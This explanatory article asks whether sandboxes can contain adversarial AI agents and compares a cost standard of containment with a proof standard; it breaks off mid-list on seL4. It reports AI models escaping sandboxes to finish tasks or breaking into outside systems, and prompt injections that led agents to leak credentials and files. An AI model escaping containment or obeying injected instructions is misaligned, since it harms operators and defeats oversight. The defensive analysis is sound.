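# Can a sandbox be made hard enough to hold an adversarial AI agent?

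## Sandboxes, adversarial agents and two standards of containment

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses the code inside it can reach. Cloud companies use sandboxes to run many customers' programs on one machine, and developers now put AI agents in them too. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell or a browser, over many steps. A coding assistant, for example, is an agent that reads, writes and runs code for a developer. An agent becomes adversarial when it works against its operator, whether because someone else steers it or because of its own behaviour. People who build sandboxes for such agents disagree about whether a sandbox must be unbreakable, or whether it is enough that breaking it would take more time and money, and carry more risk of discovery, than the attacker can accept.

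### How an agent comes to run code

A language model produces only text. To act, it needs a second program, the agent loop, which gives it a task and a list of tools. The model writes a shell command, the loop runs it and feeds the output back as new text, and the model writes the next command. The commands run inside the sandbox. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, used a minimal version of this design to test whether models could break out. Their agents had one tool for running shell commands in the sandbox and one for submitting an answer.

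This removes a step from the usual attack. Someone who wants to take over a company's server normally has to get code running on it first, for example through a flaw in a website or a stolen password, and defenders put much of their effort into preventing that. An agent's operator has already given it a shell, so the only barrier left to test is the sandbox itself. In most of the tasks that Marchand and colleagues set, the agent also had root (administrator rights) inside the sandbox.

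### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The host is the machine on which the sandbox runs. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and hardware for every other program. Programs reach the kernel through system calls, of which Linux had about 350 in 2019. A flaw in the code behind one of those calls can give a program control of the kernel, and therefore of the machine. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a comparison of three isolation technologies, places them on a spectrum by how much work they move out of the host's kernel. The five types below roughly follow that order, from weakest to strongest, though some of the rankings are disputable.

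An **operating-system process sandbox** runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the host, whose kernel blocks certain actions. Seatbelt does this on macOS, and bubblewrap and Landlock do it on Linux. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a version for its coding assistant, Claude Code, in which commands may read files, may write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. The sandbox shares the host's kernel and any of the user's files that the rules do not hide, so a loose rule exposes the files it should have covered, and a kernel flaw exposes everything. The developers of gVisor, a rival technology, describe code behind such rules as one system call away from compromising the host. They have a product to promote, but the code can indeed attack the kernel that enforces the rules.

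**Container.** A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the process list and the network, while the program still runs on the host's kernel. Linux combines several features to create containers, and *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter on system calls as the most important of them for security. A tight filter breaks software, because a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224.

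All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug in one is a bug in all (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). The news site The Record reported that two Linux flaws in the spring of 2026, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, each offered a way out of a container to the whole host, and that Dirty Frag affected nearly all Linux distributions. According to a security specialist cited by InfoQ (2026), clusters in which several customers share a kernel were among the systems most exposed to Copy Fail. However, a kernel flaw does not always lead to an escape. A Red Hat employee used Copy Fail to gain root inside a container on the company's own platform almost at once, but could not reach the host because other controls held. This evidence is limited, since it comes from one person testing his employer's product.

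Whether a container is stronger than a process sandbox depends on how each is set up. Marchand and colleagues found that large models easily escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes, such as excessive privileges or access to the software that manages the containers. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) ranks containers below microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt, macOS's process sandbox, because it shares the host's kernel yet enforces a policy from within that kernel.

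**User-space kernel.** gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the sandboxed code and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and handles the code's system calls itself. According to gVisor (2019), the Sentry at the time implemented 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls and could make at most 68 to the host. Each sandbox has its own Sentry, but all sandboxes share the host's kernel and processor. A flaw in the Sentry gives an attacker control of only the Sentry. To take over the host, the attacker needs a second flaw in the host's kernel, which shares no code with the Sentry.

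*Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines one of the leaks that bypass both kernels. Sandboxes that start from the same container image may use the same stored files, and timing differences can then pass information between them. An attacker who exploits such a side channel learns something about a neighbouring sandbox but doesn't gain control of anything.

A **microVM** is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices. Like any virtual machine, it runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware, and the processor helps to keep it apart from the host. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, supplies the simulated disk, network card and other devices. Firecracker, Amazon's monitor for microVMs, has about 50,000 lines of code, and Agache and colleagues report that it starts a microVM in under 125 milliseconds.

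An attacker who breaks the guest's kernel gains only the guest. But the guest and host still share the monitor, the processor and the parts of the host's kernel that run guests and carry their traffic, and a flaw in any of these can expose the host. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes an October 2026 case in which a researcher got from a Firecracker guest to root on the host. The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker. The researcher had left out the jailer, a wrapper that restricts the monitor and that production systems are meant to use, and Amazon said its own cloud services were unaffected. Firecracker has also had flaws of its own. In April, Amazon's cloud division disclosed one that might let someone with root in a guest run code on the host, though only under further conditions (AWS, 2026).

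**Full virtual machine.** A full virtual machine has the same architecture as a microVM but imitates a computer more fully. QEMU, the usual monitor on Linux, can simulate more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. This lets a full virtual machine run almost any operating system, but it also puts more code within the guest's reach. Its place at the top of the list is therefore a convention, and a carefully built microVM may well be harder to escape. An escape from either kind threatens the host and every other guest on it. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* reports such a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel on which both QEMU and Firecracker commonly rely. The faulty code runs when one virtual machine runs inside another, so most standard installations never use it.

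gVisor's position is the most contested. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates its isolation as weaker than full virtualization because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. gVisor's *Security Model* argues, in effect, that virtual machines also rely on the host's operating system, and that virtualization hardware alone makes a system neither more nor less secure. The Firecracker breakout in October partly supports this argument, since the guest escaped through ordinary kernel code on the host. No measurement settles the matter. Agache and colleagues could set numerical targets for speed and memory, but found that isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative".

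### Where adversarial behaviour comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks into three sources: users, outside attackers and the model itself. A user may direct the agent to do harm, out of malice or to get around an inconvenient safety check. An outsider may attack the agent, often through prompt injection, in which text the model reads, such as a web page or a project's documentation, makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The model may also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task they had been given. Anthropic says more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions.

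Real cases can mix these sources. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from an outsider, but the model had no reason to treat the instruction as unusual because the legitimate user had entered it.

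Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and has full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the cause. This is sensible for judging the sandbox's strength, since a kernel flaw works the same way whatever the motive. The cause matters more in arguments about the cost of an attack. A criminal who steers an agent has a budget and something to lose if caught, but it is far from obvious that either is true of a model that breaks out because escaping looked like the next step in its task.

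### Escape and exfiltration

Escape means gaining access outside the sandbox without the operator's permission. Exfiltration means moving data to a place its owner did not authorise. The two often appear together in accounts of attacks, but they cross different boundaries. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between the sandbox and the host, which protects the machine, from the boundary between the sandbox and the network, which protects the data inside the sandbox.

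The tests by Marchand and colleagues show that an agent can escape without exfiltrating data. An agent succeeded if it read a file on the host, outside its container. The host was a virtual machine built for the tests, so nobody lost any data when an agent escaped.

Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, shows the opposite case. It ran the agent in a full virtual machine with an egress control, a rule on which traffic may leave the sandbox. The control was an allowlist of destinations, which included Anthropic's own service because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions that led the agent to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account on that service. The virtual machine held, and a stronger one would not have prevented the upload, because the egress control checked where the data was going but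 not whose account would receive it.

### The cost standard and the proof standard

The cost standard judges a sandbox by whether breaching it would take more time, money, skill and risk of discovery than the attacker can bear. The gVisor engineers (2019) assumed that anyone with enough time and resources could compromise any boundary, so they tried to make the work as slow and expensive as possible at every layer. Security engineers call the effort an attacker needs the work factor. A verdict under this standard always depends on who the attacker is and what they stand to gain, and it may no longer hold if attacks become easier. The standard also lets the required strength vary with the sandbox's use. In *Sandboxing and AI*, Kingscote (2026) thinks that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine, while tests of an agent's hacking ability need a whole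 system of controls around them.

A sandbox meets the proof standard if a mathematical argument shows that, under stated assumptions, no sequence of actions by the code inside can cause a breach. One such assumption might be that the processor works as specified. The attacker's budget does not matter under this standard, but the assumptions and the definition of a breach do. A proof that rules out escape, for example, may not rule out an upload to a permitted address. Agache and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of containment for Firecracker. They rely instead on a small amount of code, a programming language that prevents common memory errors, and automated tests.

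Developers of agents often use a different pair of terms, deterministic and probabilistic. A deterministic control is a limit that the system enforces whatever the model decides, such as a blocked network connection. Repeating an identical attempt against the block does not help, but "deterministic" does not mean that the control has been proved to work. A probabilistic defence, such as safety training, only makes a bad action less likely, so an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance of success. Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark of prompt injection, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the figure rose to between 5% and 6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adapt them.

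That holds only if the software actually blocks the connection. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, an open-source tool that restricts files and network access on a developer's machine, is deterministic in design. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that early versions did not properly enforce the network limit when the operator had listed no permitted domains. Code inside the sandbox could therefore make connections in the configuration that looks strictest. The notice rates the severity as low. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* relays researchers' account of another flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox, present from the feature's general release in October 2025. Anthropic, which said it had found the problem before the researchers reported it, shipped the fix on 31 March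 2026. During those five months, an attacker who knew of the flaw could have bypassed this deterministic control without relying on luck.

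## The case for making escape and theft too costly

Engineers who favour the cost standard assume that sandboxes will have flaws like the one Anthropic fixed in March 2026. They try to make such flaws hard to find and use, and to limit what an intruder can steal before someone intervenes.

### Work factor

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explained why perfect security was unachievable. A secure system must prevent every unauthorised use of its information, so proving that a system is secure requires showing that its designers anticipated every possible threat. In 1975 nobody had a method for building large general-purpose systems without flaws. Testers had tried to break into many such systems and had always succeeded.

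The two authors took the idea of a work factor from physical security analysts. A designer compares the effort needed to get round a protection with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which allows 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations. Someone typing a guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days to try them all. A computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second to try the same combinations.

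That calculation is easy because the attacker can only guess. Many other protections withstand any amount of systematic trying if they work as designed, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that reliable estimates of such a wait or search were "very difficult to make", and therefore warned that the work factor applied only imperfectly to computers. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later commentary, adds that "tiger teams" of testers were finding flaws systematically in the early 1970s, but that the field had too little experience to turn their results into estimates.

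This caveat applies to sandboxes, because an agent has to find a flaw to escape and no one can tell from the design how long that will take. The alternative is to measure it by having attackers try to escape and recording what they spend. AI agents have made this much easier.

### What a safe's rating tells the buyer

Safe makers have measured resistance in this way for decades. UL, an American organisation that tests products and sets safety standards, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand attack. A TL-15 safe has held out against tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take far longer. The testers have the maker's blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand to study it. A safe fails if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch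 hole through the door or front face. UL (2009) also lists stronger classes, the highest of which covers tools, torches and explosives.

This rating is honest about the fact that the safe will open. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* describes the TL-15 class as offering "a limited degree of protection" against common hand tools. The rating also shows which parts the testers attacked. They attacked only the door and front of an ordinary TL-30 safe, so a buyer concerned about the back needs a TL-30X6, which has passed the test on all six sides.

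An equivalent label for a sandbox might record that a team with the full source code and a given skill level and budget tried for 200 hours to read a file on the host and failed. It would also need to include whether the team attacked the network rules.

However, a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe must spend about as long on the next, whereas someone who finds a flaw in a sandbox can use it against every copy that still has the flaw, often within seconds. The 200 hours would therefore apply only to the first breach, and the rating would no longer hold once the flaw became known.

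### When an attack pays

The economic side of the cost standard fits into one inequality. An attack pays when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* is what success is worth to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of trying. The cost includes staff, computing time and tools, and also the loss the attacker expects from discovery, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty. Suppose that a set of cloud credentials would bring a criminal $50,000 and that an attempt to steal them has a one in ten chance of success. The attempt pays if it costs less than $5,000.

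A defender can change any of these terms. A stronger sandbox lowers *p* and raises *C*, and monitoring raises *C* by adding the risk of discovery. Removing valuable credentials from the sandbox lowers *V* and is often the easiest change.

The inequality also supports what may be practitioners' best argument against trying to build a perfect sandbox. Attackers take the cheapest route to what they want, and the sandbox is only one route. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model. The list includes bribery, extortion and break-ins, and the report mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Once breaking the sandbox costs more than bribing an employee, spending more on the sandbox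 does little to deter a thief who can do either.

This argument is strong against an outside attacker but weaker against the agent itself. An agent confined to a sandbox cannot plant a cable. Its routes out are the sandbox's flaws, the traffic its operator permits and the people who read its output, so extra spending on the sandbox stays useful for longer.

Analysts can easily overestimate *C*. They often price an attack by what it would cost to develop from nothing, for example $500,000 for a tool that exploits a flaw in the Chrome browser to run an attacker's code. RAND points out that a state or another well-organised group develops such tools once and uses them many times, so each further attack costs far less. If the tool works against 100 targets, its development cost is $5,000 per target. A sandbox that looks too expensive to attack for one company's secrets may then be worth attacking.

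Repeated attempts raise *p*, as the prompt-injection results for Claude Opus 4.7 showed. If each attempt requires almost no resources, limiting its chance of success to 1% offers little protection, because 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*V* is the value to the attacker, not the loss to the owner. A thief may sell a company's customer records for a few thousand dollars while the company pays millions to deal with the theft. The inequality helps predict who will attack, but an owner needs a separate estimate of the damage to decide how much protection to buy.

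### Matching protection to the attacker's budget

RAND turned this reasoning into a scale. The 2024 report describes five classes of attacker, called operational capacities, and pairs each with the security level needed to stop it.

| Level | Attacker | Effort | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
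| 3 | Criminal syndicate | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 also covers insiders, who have much less money than a syndicate but already have access. Attackers at levels 4 and 5 can also use state resources other than money, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

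The researchers asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of the 38 methods was for each class of attacker. They used the ratings to decide what each level requires, placing each countermeasure at the lowest level where attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. The experts largely agreed about the three weaker classes but much less about the two stronger ones. The levels therefore rest on expert opinion, and a system can be rated level 3 without having been tested against a $1 million attack.

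In July 2026, RAND published a follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which applied the same five classes to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. The twenty experts in the report's workshop judged several kinds of attack feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, including the use of exposed credentials and badly configured systems. These attacks exploit the defender's mistakes, so they may cost almost nothing even against a system that would cost millions to break if it were set up as designed.

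Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have also begun to turn the description of the top level into a specification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published as a first draft in March, is meant for laboratories that want to withstand the $1 billion attacker by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and security features in AI chips. The authors also want to protect against AI models that try to copy themselves out, and they treat such models as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this problem, but the draft contains no measures specific to it.

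Protection costs the defender money too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms have little reason to pay for level 5, because each added layer costs much more than the last while much of the benefit goes to society at large. It concludes that governments would have to share the cost and provide some of the protection themselves. This is a problem for using the cost standard to guide company policy, because a firm that weighs only its own losses will stop short of the protection that the public needs.

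### Buying time for a response

A burglar with 30 minutes of drilling ahead fails if the police arrive after 20. The security consultant Winn Schwartau built a theory of computer security on this point. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, set out the theory for security professionals, and its central formula is

*P* > *D* + *R*

*P* is how long the protection delays the attacker. *D* is the time from the start of the attack until the defender detects it, and *R* is the time from detection until the defender stops it. If *P* is greater than *D* + *R*, the defender stops the attack before the attacker gets through the protection.

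Schwartau illustrates the formula with a robbery at a jeweller's shop. The robbers assume that the police will need two minutes to arrive after the alarm. With one second for detection, *D* + *R* is 121 seconds. If the window breaks at the first blow, *P* is zero and the robbers have the full 121 seconds. A pane that took three minutes to break would stop the robbery, because the police would arrive first.

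In an article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau argued that static defences always fall to an attacker with enough force, so defenders should speed up detection and reaction. He also argued that defenders can time their own detection and reaction, but he considered protection "unmeasurable". This second reason is harder to reconcile with the cost standard. In slides from 2015, he noted that safes have ratings and asked whether anyone could rate a firewall, the device that filters a network's traffic. In effect, he answered Saltzer and Schroeder's caveat by relying on *P* as little as possible.

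But the formula still requires a value for *P*. If a company takes ten minutes to detect and stop an intruder, the sandbox must hold for longer than that to keep the company safe. An attacker who arrives with a working exploit may need only a few seconds to get through, in which case fast detection and reaction limit the damage but do not prevent the breach.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace stronger protection. They gave the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can easily get at the papers but must damage the cabinet, so the owner will know. But they noted that computer break-ins usually leave no physical damage and that a clever attacker can erase the records. *D* is therefore dependable only if the intruder cannot reach the logs, and the incidents of 2026 show that even intact logs do not guarantee a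 quick response.

### Theft as a rate

Defenders can calculate *P* for one part of the problem, data theft, because moving data out takes time. Stealing *S* bits through a channel that carries *B* bits a second takes *S*/*B* seconds. If defenders have a reliable upper limit on *B*, this work factor is as exact as the one for the four-letter password.

The US Department of Defense used this approach in the 1980s. Its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, first appeared in 1983, and the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books* records that the department adopted a slightly revised version as a standard in 1985. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, deals with programs that pass information in ways the system's rules forbid. For example, a program might slow the machine down and speed it up again in a pattern that another program can read.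 The timing leak between gVisor sandboxes that share stored files works on a related principle.

The guideline does not require designers to remove every such channel, because doing so can make a system too slow for its legitimate users. It sets thresholds instead:

- A channel that carries more than 100 bits a second counts as "high". Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and the authors thought it wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device could print it.
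- A channel below 1 bit a second is acceptable in most settings, given what it might cost to reduce it further.
- A system should, wherever possible, be able to audit the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and act on it.

These numbers reflect the equipment and budgets of the early 1980s. Their significance now depends on the size of the secret. The table shows how long it takes to move three kinds of data at each threshold and at 100 million bits a second, a fairly ordinary network speed.

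| Rate | 256-bit key | 10 MB code repository | 1 TB of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 25 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit a second | 4 minutes | 2.5 years | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits a second | 2.6 seconds | 9 days | 2,500 years |
| 100 million bits a second | At once | Under 1 second | 22 hours |

Slowing a channel protects large secrets but does almost nothing for small ones. At 1 bit a second, the weights are safe for any practical purpose, and the repository is fairly safe because much of the code will have changed before the copy is complete. But a key leaks in about four minutes, and even at the guideline's lowest threshold, below which no audit is called for, it leaks in less than an hour.

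Schwartau's formula gives the same result. With *S*/*B* substituted for *P*, it becomes *S*/*B* > *D* + *R*. At 1 bit a second, the defender would have 4 minutes and 16 seconds to notice and stop a leak of the key, and two and a half years for the repository.

The relevant size is that of the smallest extract worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the whole. A 10 MB repository can contain a 20-character password or a short function that holds the company's main trade secret. An AI agent can read the whole repository inside the sandbox, pick out the valuable part and send only that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly note that a person can pass on some of the ideas behind AI models in a brief conversation or a few lines of code. They conclude that such ideas are harder to protect than model weights, and recommend dividing up knowledge so that few people and machines hold all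 of it.

The better way to protect keys is to keep them out of the sandbox. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about sandboxes, describes a commercial one in which the code sees only a placeholder in place of the key. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays its traffic, replaces the placeholder with the real key when a request goes to an approved service. Even a fast covert channel can then leak only the placeholder. This prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still misuse it through the proxy.

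### Bandwidth limits on model weights

Model weights, by contrast, are very large, and a thief usually needs nearly all of them. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online essay, proposes capping the total data that leaves a model's servers. Customers receive text, which takes up little space, so the cap can be low. If it is low enough, even an attacker with complete control of the servers cannot get the weights out. According to the essay, a looser cap would also help, because the attacker would have to take over a large share of the permitted traffic.

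How low the cap on outgoing data must be depends on how long the defender wants a theft to take. If stealing 1 TB of weights should take 30 days, a laboratory could let out about 3 million bits a second. If it should take two years, by which time newer models may have made the stolen one much less valuable, the limit would be about 127,000 bits a second, or 1.4 GB a day. A small internal project could work within that limit, but a popular service could not. A company that sends its customers 1 TB of text a day needs a cap at least that high, and an intruder who used all of it would have the weights in a day. Somebody would presumably notice, because no customer would receive any text. An intruder who used 1% of the traffic would need 100 days and would be much harder to detect.

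Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It called them "preliminary" and listed them among more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. At that stage, the limits worked together with detection, so that the system could identify a theft in progress from unusual traffic and block it. The company expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed, even after breaking into much of its network. The announcement doesn't give the rate, so outsiders cannot work out how much the limits would delay a theft. The company also reported a side benefit: setting the limits had forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Rinberg, who wrote a paper on the subject with a member of Anthropic's staff and others, also says the company has adopted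 upload limits.

Thiergart and colleagues go further and remove the dependence on detection. Their draft standard still asks for monitoring, but it also keeps the weights in isolated enclaves and requires hardware that physically limits the outgoing data rate. The limit should be low enough to make theft infeasible on any timescale that matters, even if monitoring fails to detect it. In Schwartau's terms, *P* is so large that *D* hardly matters.

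Of all the measures in this field, such a limit comes closest to providing a work factor that a defender can calculate. The calculation assumes that the data has no other way out and that the limiting device works, and Saltzer and Schroeder's caveat applies to both assumptions. The reasoning is still much simpler than for a whole kernel, because engineers have to check a device with one simple function rather than millions of lines of code.

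The approach in the draft depends on a model being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and the draft calls for other controls where it isn't. To keep the output small, laboratories might remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or send out summaries of results. Anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The authors concede that this could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, and they list the problem as an open question.

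### Blaming the sandbox

The incidents of 2026 publicly tested the cost standard. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many people took this as evidence that advanced models can no longer be contained, but two practitioners blamed the test environment.

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks, given suitable hacking software. He thought people were surprised only because they "assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". If he is right, this sandbox was easy to break, and the escape is little evidence of how a well-built one would perform. Ptacek was giving an opinion, not a test result. His claim is also not very reassuring, since it implies that a model anyone can download could breach most networks.

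Rob Whiteley, the chief executive of Coder, made the argument at greater length in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He wrote that many sandboxes lack basic network restrictions and separation of privileges, and that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder sells sandboxes, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But he also says that the models got through a proxy by exploiting a flaw that was unknown at the time. Careful configuration would not have removed that flaw, though a better design might not have relied entirely on one proxy.

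Whiteley complains, more usefully, that buyers cannot tell a good sandbox from a bad one. He notes that RAND's levels do not help because they concern the theft of weights from a laboratory, not whether a particular sandbox will hold an agent. He recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project from March 2026 that has scored 26 products on seven layers, including isolation from the host, the network boundary and the handling of credentials. It rates the strength of each layer from 0 (nothing enforces the limit) through 2 (software enforces it, but an operator could reconfigure it) to 4 (the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox).

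This is a step towards a rating, but it is still far from the label on a safe. Whiteley says that nearly all of the scores come from reading documentation, whereas UL's testers attack the safe. The scores also describe the type of mechanism, not how long it would withstand an attack. Under the taxonomy's rules, a sandbox counts as having dealt with data theft if its file, network and credential layers all score at least 2. Whiteley estimates that OpenAI's network boundary would have scored exactly 2, enough to pass at that layer, but the models got through it. The project supplies a program that checks whether a sandbox has the mechanisms its maker claims, and Whiteley wants to use it to obtain verified scores. Even a verified score, though, would not show a buyer how long an informed attacker had tried and failed to break in, as a TL-30 label does.

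## The case for a boundary that can be proved

Supporters of the proof standard want a boundary with no flaws, so even a TL-30 label for sandboxes would not satisfy them. They argue that an attacker better than the testers might need only a minute to defeat the sandbox, and that AI agents may become better attackers than any team of testers.

### Rare flaws and deliberate searches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this argument with numbers in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of making the program misbehave. A computer that had tried a billion random inputs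 a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found one that did. But an attacker who understands the program looks for the programmer's mistake and builds an input that triggers it.

Engineers therefore learn little about such flaws from ordinary use. A sandbox can run millions of harmless jobs without failing and still be breached by the first attacker. If it has no flaws, an attacker cannot escape it, however intelligent that attacker is.

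Yudkowsky advises removing assumptions from the argument that a system is secure. A programmer worried that a password file will be stolen might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere. The computer can still decrypt the file, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. A better designer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can compare with a login attempt but can't turn back into the password. The sandbox that gives an agent a placeholder instead of a real key follows the same principle.

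He wants one main defence simple enough to trust, with others behind it in case it fails. He does not ask for a mathematical proof, though, and his security professional says that nobody is ever absolutely secure.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call for a proof in *Provably safe systems*. They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in all models has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events must violate the property. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that sequence, but no AI, however intelligent, can do what a valid proof rules out.

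This is right about whether a proof exists, but engineers know only whether they have found one. A sandbox that nobody has proved secure may be secure anyway. A flawed sandbox may still meet the cost standard, if finding the flaw takes longer than the attacker has. The case for insisting on proof therefore depends on how easy it becomes to find flaws.

The two authors also point out that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could write both a program and the proof that it is safe, and people would need to trust only the checker and the statement being proved. In 2023 the authors thought AI could not yet do this well enough but soon would be able to. They also want proof-checking hardware in drones and DNA synthesisers, and verified code in place of neural networks, but a verified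 sandbox requires neither.

### The confinement problem

A proof needs an exact statement of what must not happen. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The computer already prevents the program from reading or changing anything else, but the program might still send its owner the data. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that a customer who gets wrong results can produce them as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. A developer who lets an AI agent work on private code is in much the same position as this customer.

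Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds:

- **Storage channels.** The service writes the data to a file that its owner can read later. Even permission to read files may be enough. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, the service can signal one bit at a time by opening and closing files.
- **Legitimate channels.** The service has to send its owner some information, such as a bill, and can encode data in the amounts.
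- **Covert channels.** The service signals through side effects that nobody intended for communication, such as changes in the machine's speed.

Lampson found it "quite impractical" to forbid the confined program from calling any other program, because even routine help from the operating system, such as reading a disk or sharing processor time, can carry a signal. The customer therefore has to trust the kernel, and the kernel has to block every channel. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the kernel could slow the program down or add pointless disk traffic to hide its real activity. Where masking would take too many resources, the customer can accept a limited leak, as the Orange Book's guideline on covert channels later allowed.

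Blocking every channel requires a complete list of them. Lampson doubted that anyone could draw one up rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity.

### Noninterference

Noninterference avoids the need for such a list by describing what an observer can learn. Suppose that Alice and Bob share a computer and that Alice has private data. Imagine two copies of the computer that differ only in that data, so Bob cannot tell them apart. If both copies take the same step, Bob must still be unable to tell them apart. With *s* ~ *t* meaning that states *s* and *t* look identical to Bob, the condition is:

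if *s* ~ *t*, then step(*s*) ~ step(*t*)

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates a violation with two small machines, each with a private and a public storage slot. Alice's private slot holds 0 in the first machine and 1 in the second, while the public slot, which Bob can see, holds 0 in both. Both machines then run the instruction "if the private slot holds 1, set the public slot to 1". Bob now sees 0 on the first machine and 1 on the second, so he has learned Alice's secret even though no instruction copied it.

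If the condition holds for every step from every state, it also holds for any number of steps. It therefore covers every program that an agent in Alice's place could write, including attacks that nobody has thought of. The proof of integrity is similar, but it must show that one user's actions leave another user's private data unchanged.

However, the theorem covers only what Bob can observe in the mathematical model. If the model has no clock, the theorem does not cover what a real Bob could learn by timing his own programs.

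### What the seL4 proofs establish

The operating-system kernel seL4 showed that proofs of this kind are possible for working software. It is a microkernel, which keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Its developers used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. They built up the argument in four stages:

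1. **Specification.** The developers described mathematically what each kernel operation should do.
2. **Code.** In 2009 they proved that the kernel's C code behaves as the specification requires. Their own account, *seL4*, says that this proof assumed a correct compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware.
3. **Binary.** A processor runs the output of a compiler, not the C code itself, so a compiler error could undo the second stage. On the processors that it supports, an automatic tool now checks that output against the C code, and users no longer have to trust the compiler.
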